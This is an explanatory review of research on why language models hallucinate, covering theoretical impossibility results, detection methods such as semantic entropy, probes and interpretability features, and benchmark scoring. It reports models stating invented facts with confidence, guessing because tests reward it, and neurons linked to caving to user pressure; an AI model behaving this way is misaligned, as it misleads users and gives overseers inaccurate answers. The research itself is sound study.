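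*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to the use of calibration itself. A model's confidence can be well calibrated even if the model doesn't give answers in proportion to it. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 70 percent sure of one date and 30 percent sure of another. If it always gives the more probable date, it will be right 70 percent of the time. If it samples in proportion to its confidence, it will be right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kalai and Vempala assume that models sample in proportion to their confidence.

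Some hallucinations about facts that a model partly knows come from sampling, and would disappear if the model always gave its most probable answer. This would not help with a birthday that the model has never seen, because when all 365 dates are equally probable, the model is right 1 time in 365 whether it samples or picks the top date.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat confident hallucination as a form of miscalibration, whereas Kalai and colleagues derive hallucination from good calibration. The two claims are compatible because a model's probabilities can be calibrated even when the confidence of its wording is not. For example, a model can give each date a probability of 1/365 of being someone's birthday and then write "3 July" in the same tone it would use for Einstein's birthday.

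A finished system can still avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, responds "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. They claim that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and attribute the guessing that remains after post-training largely to how developers score their models.

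### False dates and impossible dates

The theorem is about plausible texts, so it assumes the model has already ruled out nonsense. Kalai and colleagues show that it still holds with a third group of nonsensical texts, which count as errors when the model writes them. In both versions, the model makes errors about birthdays because it fails to separate true statements from false ones that could equally well have been true.

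Learning which dates are impossible would barely reduce a model's errors about birthdays it has not seen. Twelve months of 31 days would give 372 combinations of day and month, but only 365 are real dates in an ordinary year. A model that guessed evenly among all 372, including impossible ones such as 31 June, would be wrong 99.731 percent of the time. A model that guessed evenly among the 365 real dates would be wrong 99.726 percent of the time, which is about one fewer error in every 20,000 answers.

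## Whether any training could rule out false statements

The singleton formula need not hold for an uncalibrated model. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim more broadly that every language model must hallucinate, regardless of its design, its training text or how the question is worded.

### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues treat a model as a program that gives one answer to each question, and they assume that each question has exactly one correct answer. They count any other answer as a hallucination. Taken literally, this definition includes wrong sums and even "I don't know", so it covers much more than plausible falsehoods stated as fact.

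The proof uses diagonalization, which Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and a list of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on.

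| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Each model is wrong about the question that shares its number. A stronger version makes the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of models 1 to n. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, model 2 is wrong about every question from the second onwards, and every model on the list makes infinitely many mistakes. The list can include all the models now in use.

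The reasoning is sound, but it fixes the models first and then picks correct answers that contradict them. Adam Kalai's birthday, by contrast, was settled long before anyone trained DeepSeek-V3. The proof shows that no model on the list is right under every conceivable set of correct answers, but not that a model must be wrong about the actual world. A program can even work out the contrived answers from the list of models, so some program that isn't on the list gets every question right.

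In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the mathematics but object that infinitely many mistakes can still be rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question after the twentieth wrong makes infinitely many mistakes, but users will see one only about once in a million questions.

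Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough error-free training data, drawn from the same source as users' questions, can make the probability of a mistake as small as one likes. Their proof uses a program that memorizes questions with their answers and returns an empty string for anything else. Because the proof assumes nothing about language, the amount of data it requires grows exponentially with the length of the questions. A 20-character question made of 26 letters and a space could take about 4 × 10²⁸ forms, while DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. Suzuki and colleagues don't propose building a chatbot this way. They use the proof to argue that the diagonal argument can't explain why hallucinations are common in practice, so the cause must lie in the data or the training method.

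Xu and colleagues also list problems that take too long to compute. For example, no model whose running time grows only polynomially can write out every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, because there are 2ⁿ of them, or more than 10¹⁵ when *n* = 50. A model can still avoid a false statement by replying that it can't finish the list. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't cover systems that consult a database or other tools. They add that their work doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computing power. Recalling a birthday is such a problem, so the theorem doesn't explain why models get birthdays wrong.

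Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, object that the definition makes impossibility far too easy to prove. For example, if a sequence of 0s and 1s can continue with either digit, nobody can know the next one from the beginning alone. They prefer to require only that a model's statements be valid.

### Generation as a game

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, turn that requirement into a game between an adversary and a generator. Both know a list of candidate languages, where a language is any infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one and lists its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string appears eventually. After each one, the generator must produce a string that the adversary hasn't listed yet. Nobody tells the generator whether its string belongs to the secret language.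 The generator wins if, from some point on, all its strings do.

This applies to hallucination if we treat each candidate language as the set of all true statements in one possible world. The adversary's list is then a training text without errors, and any string outside the secret language is a falsehood.

Suppose each candidate is the set of multiples of some whole number *k*, and the adversary has listed 12 and 24. Then *k* could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. In every case 36, 48 and every other multiple of 12 are valid, so the generator can safely produce them. The numbers 6 and 18 are valid if *k* is 1, 2, 3 or 6 but not if it is 4 or 12, so a generator that must avoid errors leaves them out. A birthday missing from the training text is like the number 18, because any particular date is right in some of the worlds that fit the text and wrong in others.

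With some lists of candidates, no new string is safe in this sense, so any new string the generator produces may be an error. Using the first candidate on the list that contains every example so far doesn't always work. With multiples, if the list starts with *k* = 1, the first candidate is the set of all whole numbers, which contains every example the adversary could give. The generator would never switch to another candidate, and might produce 7 when *k* is 12.

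In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's strategy, the generator keeps a candidate only if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that fits them. After the examples 12 and 24, it keeps three of the first twelve candidates, the multiples of 1, of 2 and of 12, each set inside the one before. The generator uses the last of these. They prove that the secret language eventually joins this chain and stays there. From then on, the last set in the chain is either the secret language or a part of it, so everything the generator produces is valid.

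The strategy wins for every countable list, meaning any list whose entries one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. So in this game, a generator that sees only true statements can eventually stop producing false ones for good. But the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes when the list of candidates is infinite, and the generator may never be able to detect that it has made its last mistake.

### Validity and breadth

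Avoiding falsehoods can reduce the variety of what the generator produces, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan call breadth. Leaving out 6 and 18 is an example, although with multiples the loss is temporary. If *k* is 6, the adversary must eventually list 6. A generator that always outputs multiples of the largest number dividing everything it has seen will then cover all multiples of 6, without having made any errors.

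For other lists of possible languages, the loss is permanent. Suppose the secret language is either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some starting point upwards. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator covers exactly the numbers from 0 up, which a generator with full breadth must eventually do because 0 might be the starting point. The adversary then lists −1 and continues upwards from where it left off until the generator extends its range to −1, then does the same with −2, and so on forever. This process eventually lists every whole number, so the secret language is all of them, but the generator falls short of it infinitely often.

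Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) that a generator can combine lasting validity with full breadth exactly when a learner could identify the secret language, meaning eventually settle on the right candidate. E. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 had shown that identification is impossible for most interesting lists of candidates. Letting the generator miss a finite number of strings helps in some cases. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that lacks just one of them. The generator can leave out the smallest number it hasn't seen, and will eventually miss at most one number in the secret language. But even this allowance isn't enough for the regular languages, which are far simpler than human ones.

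Chomsky and his co-authors argue that language models either overgenerate or undergenerate. This trade-off is similar, but it applies to any learner that sees only correct examples, however much computing power it has. An inborn universal grammar would narrow the range of grammars the learner has to consider, but it would not narrow the range of possible facts.

Full breadth is also a severe standard. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, cite Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei's result that, for every countable list of languages, a generator can cover at least half of the secret language with only finitely many errors. No strategy can guarantee more, because the adversary's examples may make up the other half and the generator is not allowed to repeat them.

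Panigrahi and colleagues then change the rules so that errors may continue forever at a limited rate. If *W*ₜ is the number of errors in the first *t* steps, a generator achieves rate *β* when

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \frac{W_t}{t} \leq \beta,$$

which means that the share of errors settles at or below *β* in the long run. A generator that errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in its first million steps. Its long-run rate is zero even though the errors never stop.

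They find a strict hierarchy of language collections, ranked by how low a generator can keep its error rate. For every rate above zero, some collection allows a generator to achieve that rate but no lower one. For other collections, a generator can achieve a rate of zero but can't guarantee a finite number of errors. In the worst case, for every generator, the collection contains a language from which it never produces a valid string. Breadth varies separately from the error rate, since for any error rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, some collection has exactly those limits.

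A low error rate can be misleading if the generator may repeat itself. If it makes one new false statement after every 99 repetitions of the same true one, its error rate is 1 percent, although nearly all its distinct statements are false. Panigrahi and colleagues show that the hierarchy of error rates remains when they forbid repetition.

These collections are all uncountable, meaning that their languages can't all be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. For countable collections, a finite number of errors is always enough. The hierarchy therefore doesn't imply any minimum error rate for real language models.

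### Detecting errors with and without labels

A separate program might catch a generator's errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied when this is possible. Their detector receives a growing list of true statements and can check whether the model being tested can produce any given statement. The detector must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model produces any false statements.

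Given only true statements, a detector can succeed exactly when a learner could identify the secret language, which is also the condition for full breadth. Identifying the language gives the detector the full set of true statements, so it can search all possible statements for one that the model produces but that is not in the set.

To prove the converse, Karbasi and colleagues use a detector to identify the secret language. They treat each candidate language as if it were a model, and discard it if it lacks a listed truth or if the detector flags it as containing falsehoods. Eventually, the first candidate left is the secret language.

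True statements alone may not be enough to detect hallucinations. Suppose a model produces every integer, including the negative ones, and the detector has seen only 0, 1, 2 and so on from the secret language. The model is faultless if that language contains all the integers, but it hallucinates if the language contains only the integers from 0 up. The detector can't rule out either case, however long its list gets, because the next example could always be −1.

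Labelled errors change this. If the detector eventually sees every possible statement marked as true or false, it can succeed for any countable list of languages. It checks whether the model produces any statement marked false, reports hallucination as soon as it finds one, and reports none until then. In the example, marking −1 as false would be enough to settle the question. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that labelled errors also remove the trade-off for generators, because they can show that a candidate is too large, which true examples can never do.

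Both groups see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, in which people mark bad answers. That seems reasonable, but the guarantee holds only if the labels contain no mistakes and eventually cover every falsehood. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a practical detector would need. A finding that the model hallucinates is certain because it rests on an example, but the next label could overturn a finding that it doesn't. Either finding applies to the model as a whole, so users can't rely on it to judge whether a particular answer is true. Labels help least with facts that have no pattern, such as birthdays. Marking 3 July as wrong for Kalai's birthday leaves 364 possible dates and doesn't help with anyone else's.

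### Systems that abstain

None of these proofs rules out a system that avoids false statements by declining to answer most questions. Kalai and colleagues describe one such program, which has a database and a calculator and never states a falsehood as long as the database is correct. If the program gives Au as the chemical symbol for gold, the diagonal argument could make that answer wrong only in a world where gold had a different symbol. Making the program's sums wrong would require something logically impossible. The trade-off between validity and breadth doesn't exclude the program either, because the program gives up nearly all breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a model that never hallucinates because its only output is "I am a language model".

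*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that complete abstention is truthful but wastes information a model has. Suppose a model has learned that two countries were negotiating and that one wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. Answering only "I don't have information about the outcome" leaves out useful facts. A better answer would describe the negotiations and say that the outcome is unknown, although users may find this less satisfying than an invented ending.

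The objection is fair about usefulness, but it doesn't show that hallucination is unavoidable, because the better answer contains no falsehood either. Developers can also train a language model to abstain, although abstaining at the right times is harder for it than for Kalai and colleagues' program, which only has to check whether its database has an entry. A language model has no list of the facts in its training text, so it needs some other sign that it lacks the answer.

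## What a model's internal signals reveal about what it knows

A model's own estimate of whether an answer is right could serve as that sign. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this on Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the model gave to "True", called P(True), separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. P(True) was also well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples. Accuracy rose when the researchers kept only answers that scored above 0.5.

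However, models tended to overrate their own answers. It helped to show a model many of its sampled answers to a question before asking about one of them.

The group also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly. The researchers called this probability P(IK), for "I know". When models were trained on trivia, P(IK) still helped to tell which arithmetic and programming problems they could solve, but it was poorly calibrated on those problems. P(IK) also rose when the researchers supplied a document containing the answer, although the models had been trained only on questions without documents.

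Such a score might measure how hard a question is for anyone rather than what a particular model has learned. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so at least part of the signal seems specific to the model.

Missing knowledge may be harder to detect. The larger models in the study were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but their accuracy and calibration both fell when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Choosing the best of several candidates seems to be easier for a model than recognizing that all of them are wrong.

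### Disagreement among repeated answers

Confabulations often change from one attempt to the next, so another approach is to ask the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues measure how much the answers vary in meaning, which they call semantic entropy. Comparing the wording doesn't work well, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning.

Their program first samples several answers, ten in the main experiments. A language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The probability of a group, *P*(*c*), is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, adjusted for length. If those probabilities aren't available, the group's share of the answers works about as well. Semantic entropy is

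$$H = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c).$$

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers about the target of sotorasib. Six name the right variant, G12C, three name G12D and one names a third variant. Grouping the answers by meaning gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. If all ten had named G12C, it would be 0. An entropy calculated from the wording would be 2.30 in both cases, because no two answers use the same words. Ten different birthdays for the same person would have a semantic entropy of 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers.

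Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, biology, mathematics and other questions, using models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They compared it with other methods by AUROC, which here is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy based on wording, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal numbers. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it may trail by less in more capable models.

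Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ just because they cover different topics. The program splits a biography into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

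The program can group answers incorrectly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program treated these as different in meaning and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. In another case, it wrongly treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames.

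Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the method also takes roughly ten times as much computing as simply answering the question. A later Oxford method, semantic entropy probes, is meant to require less computing, according to The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations*.

### Probes for truth and error

A probe works on a model's internal numbers, so it doesn't need repeated answers. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built probes for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Like the modal difference vectors, each probe was the difference between two averages of the model's internal numbers, one for true statements and one for false statements.

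In the two larger models, some of these probes worked well on new subjects. Probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

The probes measured more than how probable a statement was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on sets where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

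Marks and Tegmark also added a truth direction to the model's internal numbers while it labelled statements as true or false. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction taken from sentences about cities moved the labels of false Spanish translations 85 percent of the way to those of true ones. Subtracting it moved the labels of true translations 97 percent of the way to those of false ones. The model therefore seems to use something close to this direction when it labels statements.

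But a direction based on probable and improbable text also had a large effect, at 70 and 54 percent. This may be because true translations are usually also probable. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate truth from probability.

Marks and Tegmark chose statements whose truth or falsehood the models had very likely learned. They acknowledge that their probes can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Their results show that a model can represent whether a statement is true when it has learned the relevant fact, but not what happens when it hasn't.

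In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right. They tested four Mistral and Llama 3 models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on ten sets of questions. The signal of correctness was strongest at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier studies had usually looked at the last word of the response, where the signal is weaker.

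On trivia, probes at the answer scored an AUROC of 0.85 for one model and 0.83 for another, while the best methods based on output probabilities or P(True) scored 0.75 and 0.79. Probes at the end of the question, before the models had written anything, scored 0.76 and 0.77. This suggests that the models already have some information about whether they can answer.

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. For some types of error, this raised the accuracy of a Mistral model by 30 to 40 percentage points, including on questions where it usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one. On those questions, using the model's internal numbers to choose an answer worked better than taking its most common answer. The method can't help if none of the 30 answers is right, which is likely for a birthday missing from the training text.

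Because the signal is concentrated in particular words, a program could check an answer while the model is still writing it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains probes to classify each entity in a long answer as supported or hallucinated, and tests them on medical questions and mathematics as well as general facts. Entities are convenient to check because the program can locate them as they appear, whereas it often has to wait for the end of the sentence to check a full claim. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses nonlinear probes for the same purpose and reports that they detect hallucinations considerably better than linear ones.

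### How much the probes add

A probe trained on one kind of question often fails on another. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on question sets they weren't trained on, the probes usually beat chance but rarely beat the model's output probabilities, which can be used without training a probe. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals for different kinds of correctness.

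In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation. They computed directions for right and wrong answers to questions about science, school biology and common misconceptions. In two of the three models they compared, the directions were nearly at right angles, so a probe for one would give almost no information about the others. Their method detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for output probabilities. The paper originally claimed that models contain much more information than their answers reveal, but its current title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, suggests a more sceptical view.

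Marks and Tegmark achieved 95 percent transfer on a different task, so these results may not conflict with theirs. Their probes classified short statements about facts the models already knew, whereas the task in the later studies was mostly to judge whether a model had answered correctly.

A probe can also seem to detect errors when it has only detected difficult questions. If a test mixes famous and obscure subjects, recognizing the obscure ones is enough to predict many of the errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) checked this with three categories of question, on which the models' accuracy was about 62, 33 and 20 percent. Simple features of the question, including its category, predicted much of the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding the models' internal numbers improved the predictions by 2.4 percentage points overall but worsened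 them by 2.5 points among obscure questions. Both changes were small enough to be noise.

How much a model's internal signals improve error detection depends on the task. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compared detectors that used only information about the output with detectors that also used internal signals. On multiple-choice questions, adding the internal signals raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. When the task was to tell whether an identifier existed in a database, adding them raised AUROC by at most 0.004. That task left little room for improvement, since the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen.

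A model's internal signals can carry some information beyond how difficult a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models partway through their reasoning, before they had committed to an answer. Once the comparison accounted for difficulty, internal signals added little to predictions of which questions the models would get right. They could still help distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question, where difficulty doesn't vary.

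A model does not obviously have to represent whether its answer is correct, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the answer. But *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that the model itself determines whether it answers or declines, so something inside it must encode that decision.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found part of what determines this choice. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can often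 tell what activates them.

Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men* activated a known-entity feature. The misspelled "Michael Joordan", the invented film *20 Angry Men* and an invented player called Wilson Brown activated an unknown-entity feature. The group also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often.

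To see whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the smaller Gemma assistant (2 billion parameters) 100 questions about unknown entities. It normally declined some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, it declined almost all, and when they modified the model so that it could no longer represent that feature, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the known-entity feature could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown, although on average this reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and in a Llama model with 8 billion.

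The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. When the model retrieves a fact, parts of it called attention heads copy information from the name to the place where the answer will appear. Strengthening the feature made these heads copy less information from the name, even when the model knew the entity.

The features came from the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the assistant. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training used a distinction the model had already learned from predicting text. The distinction helps a base model make those predictions, because a famous player's name is a better guide to what comes next than an unfamiliar name.

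Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable copy of parts of the model, with 30 million features, and traced how the features influenced one another as the model answered. They then changed features in the original model to check their findings from the copy.

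Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when used as a base model. When used as an assistant, it replied that it could find no definite record of such a sports figure. A group of "can't answer" features drove this reply. These features seem to be active by default whenever the assistant receives a request, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

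When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies like "Hypothetical", as if unsure. As with a wrong birthday, neither sport was impossible. Without the intervention, the model avoided the error because it didn't recognize Batkin's name.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field by other people. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the known-entity and known-answer features, which suppressed the model's tendency to decline. A well-known title from the right field was then a reasonable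 guess. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-answer features, the model declined to answer.

They also asked Claude for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. The known-answer features stayed inactive, and Claude said it couldn't confidently name one. This response was valid, whereas its answer about the more familiar researcher was false.

DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers about Kalai's birthday could have a similar cause. Kalai is a published researcher, so the training text may contain the name many times without the birthday. But no one has traced the mechanism in that model, and it may instead have had a weaker tendency to decline to answer.

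The evidence for the mechanism has gaps. Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the researchers had to change features by much more than their normal range to get clear effects. They take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also chose their examples from cases where their method worked, and say it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

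Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal closer to the requested fact. In an older Gemma assistant with 2 billion parameters, they found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it responded to phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". The test included only questions that the model had tried to answer, so the model had given false answers even when a sign of missing information was present.

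### Neurons associated with hallucination

Other researchers have looked for the signal in individual neurons, the units in a model that each compute one number. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked six models each trivia question ten times. For each model, the researchers kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly, never declining. They then trained a classifier to separate the two groups using as few neurons as possible. The classifier needed fewer than one in 1,000 of a model's neurons, and in some models about one in 100,000.

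On new trivia answers, the classifiers were 70 to 84 percent accurate, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The group also tested them on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". Accuracy was between 72 and 97 percent in five models, but 43 percent in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is worse than guessing. A classifier using random neurons reached 81 percent on these questions in one Mistral model, so high accuracy on them doesn't always depend on choosing particular neurons.

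Gao and colleagues suggest that these neurons encode a general tendency to comply with the user. When they amplified the neurons, models more often accepted false premises (such as a question about the feathers of cats), relied on misleading documents, gave up correct answers when the user objected and followed harmful instructions. These effects didn't always increase steadily with amplification. The same neurons predicted hallucinations in the base models, so post-training probably didn't create them. They warn that simply suppressing the neurons isn't an effective remedy, because it can also make a model less useful.

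Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two Gemma models with 4 billion parameters, one of them trained for medicine. They again detected hallucinations from a handful of neurons. In the general model, AUROC was 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.81 on trivia, but only 0.63 on questions people typed into a search engine.

Of the 22 neurons that the method selected in the general model, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it had left out, so other neurons could probably have worked equally well. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

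Suppressing the neurons also failed to improve accuracy, which fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent on trivia and from 48.6 to 47.7 percent in the medical model. Both changes were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues count them as evidence that the neurons affect behaviour. However, much of the trivia drop may not be specific to the selected neurons, because suppressing random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2 percent. The scoring also counted refusals as incorrect, so some of the drop could come from the model declining more often. The experiment doesn't show that suppressing these neurons reduces hallucination.

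### Errors without signs of uncertainty

Semantic entropy can flag an error only if the model gives different answers to the same question. If it wrongly calls Harry Shearer British ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is confidently and systematically wrong.

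A probe might still detect such errors, since it doesn't depend on disagreement between answers. Orgad and colleagues tested this by sampling 30 answers from a model for each trivia question and sorting the questions by the pattern of those answers. They then trained probes to recognize each pattern from the model's internal numbers for a single answer. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the four models they tested.

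| Pattern in the 30 answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Alternates between a right and a wrong answer | 0.61–0.68 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |

Consistent errors were the hardest pattern to recognize. The scores were above chance, so the model's internal signals did carry some information about these errors, but much less than about scattered guesses. Gao and colleagues trained their classifiers only on questions that a model got wrong every time, but they didn't require the wrong answer to be the same each time. Their examples could therefore include questions the model answered with ten different guesses, as well as consistent errors.

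How much this matters depends on how common consistent errors are. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations made up a large part of the errors in the models they tested. They note that semantic entropy, which detects only confabulations, predicted errors better than a trained classifier that could in principle detect other kinds too. This evidence is indirect, since the classifier may have been poor at detecting any kind of error.

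Some consistent errors may be impossible to detect from a model's internal signals. Suppose the only obituary of a person in the training text misprints their birthday, and the model learns the wrong date. The name will be familiar to the model, it will give the same date in every attempt, and nothing inside it will distinguish that date from the correct ones it learned from other obituaries.

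## Why models guess, and how they learn to decline

A model can have an internal sign that it lacks a fact and still answer, as the small Gemma assistant did. Whether it declines depends largely on what its developers rewarded. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under this kind of scoring. If a question has a finite number of plausible answers and at least one of them earns the point, some answer must have a chance above zero of being right, however unsure the test-taker is. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than declining, which always earns zero. A guess at an unknown birthday has an expected score of only 1/365. But over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would score about 10 points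 and give about 3,640 false answers, and it would rank above a model that always declined.

The incentive to guess can reach a model directly, through reinforcement learning that scores answers as right or wrong. It also works indirectly, because developers use test scores to choose among training data, designs and algorithms. A method that removes falsehoods but also loses a few right answers then looks worse.

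### Ten popular benchmarks

To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four influential leaderboards in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam are single tests. Together they cover ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, models repair real software, and a faulty repair gets the same score as an admission of uncertainty.

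The exception is WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, but even it gives little credit for declining to answer. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer. Automatic graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

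Some tests do reward declining. One in the wider HELM collection describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Kalai and colleagues think that adding more tests of this kind won't help much while the headline scores still favour guessing. The review shows that the incentive is widespread, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing the incentive causes. Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

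### Two models on SimpleQA

Results from two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with no instructions about guessing. The score in the last row subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
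| Score if errors cost nothing | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score if an error costs one point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points. With a penalty of one point, both scores are negative, so a program that declined every question would beat them both.

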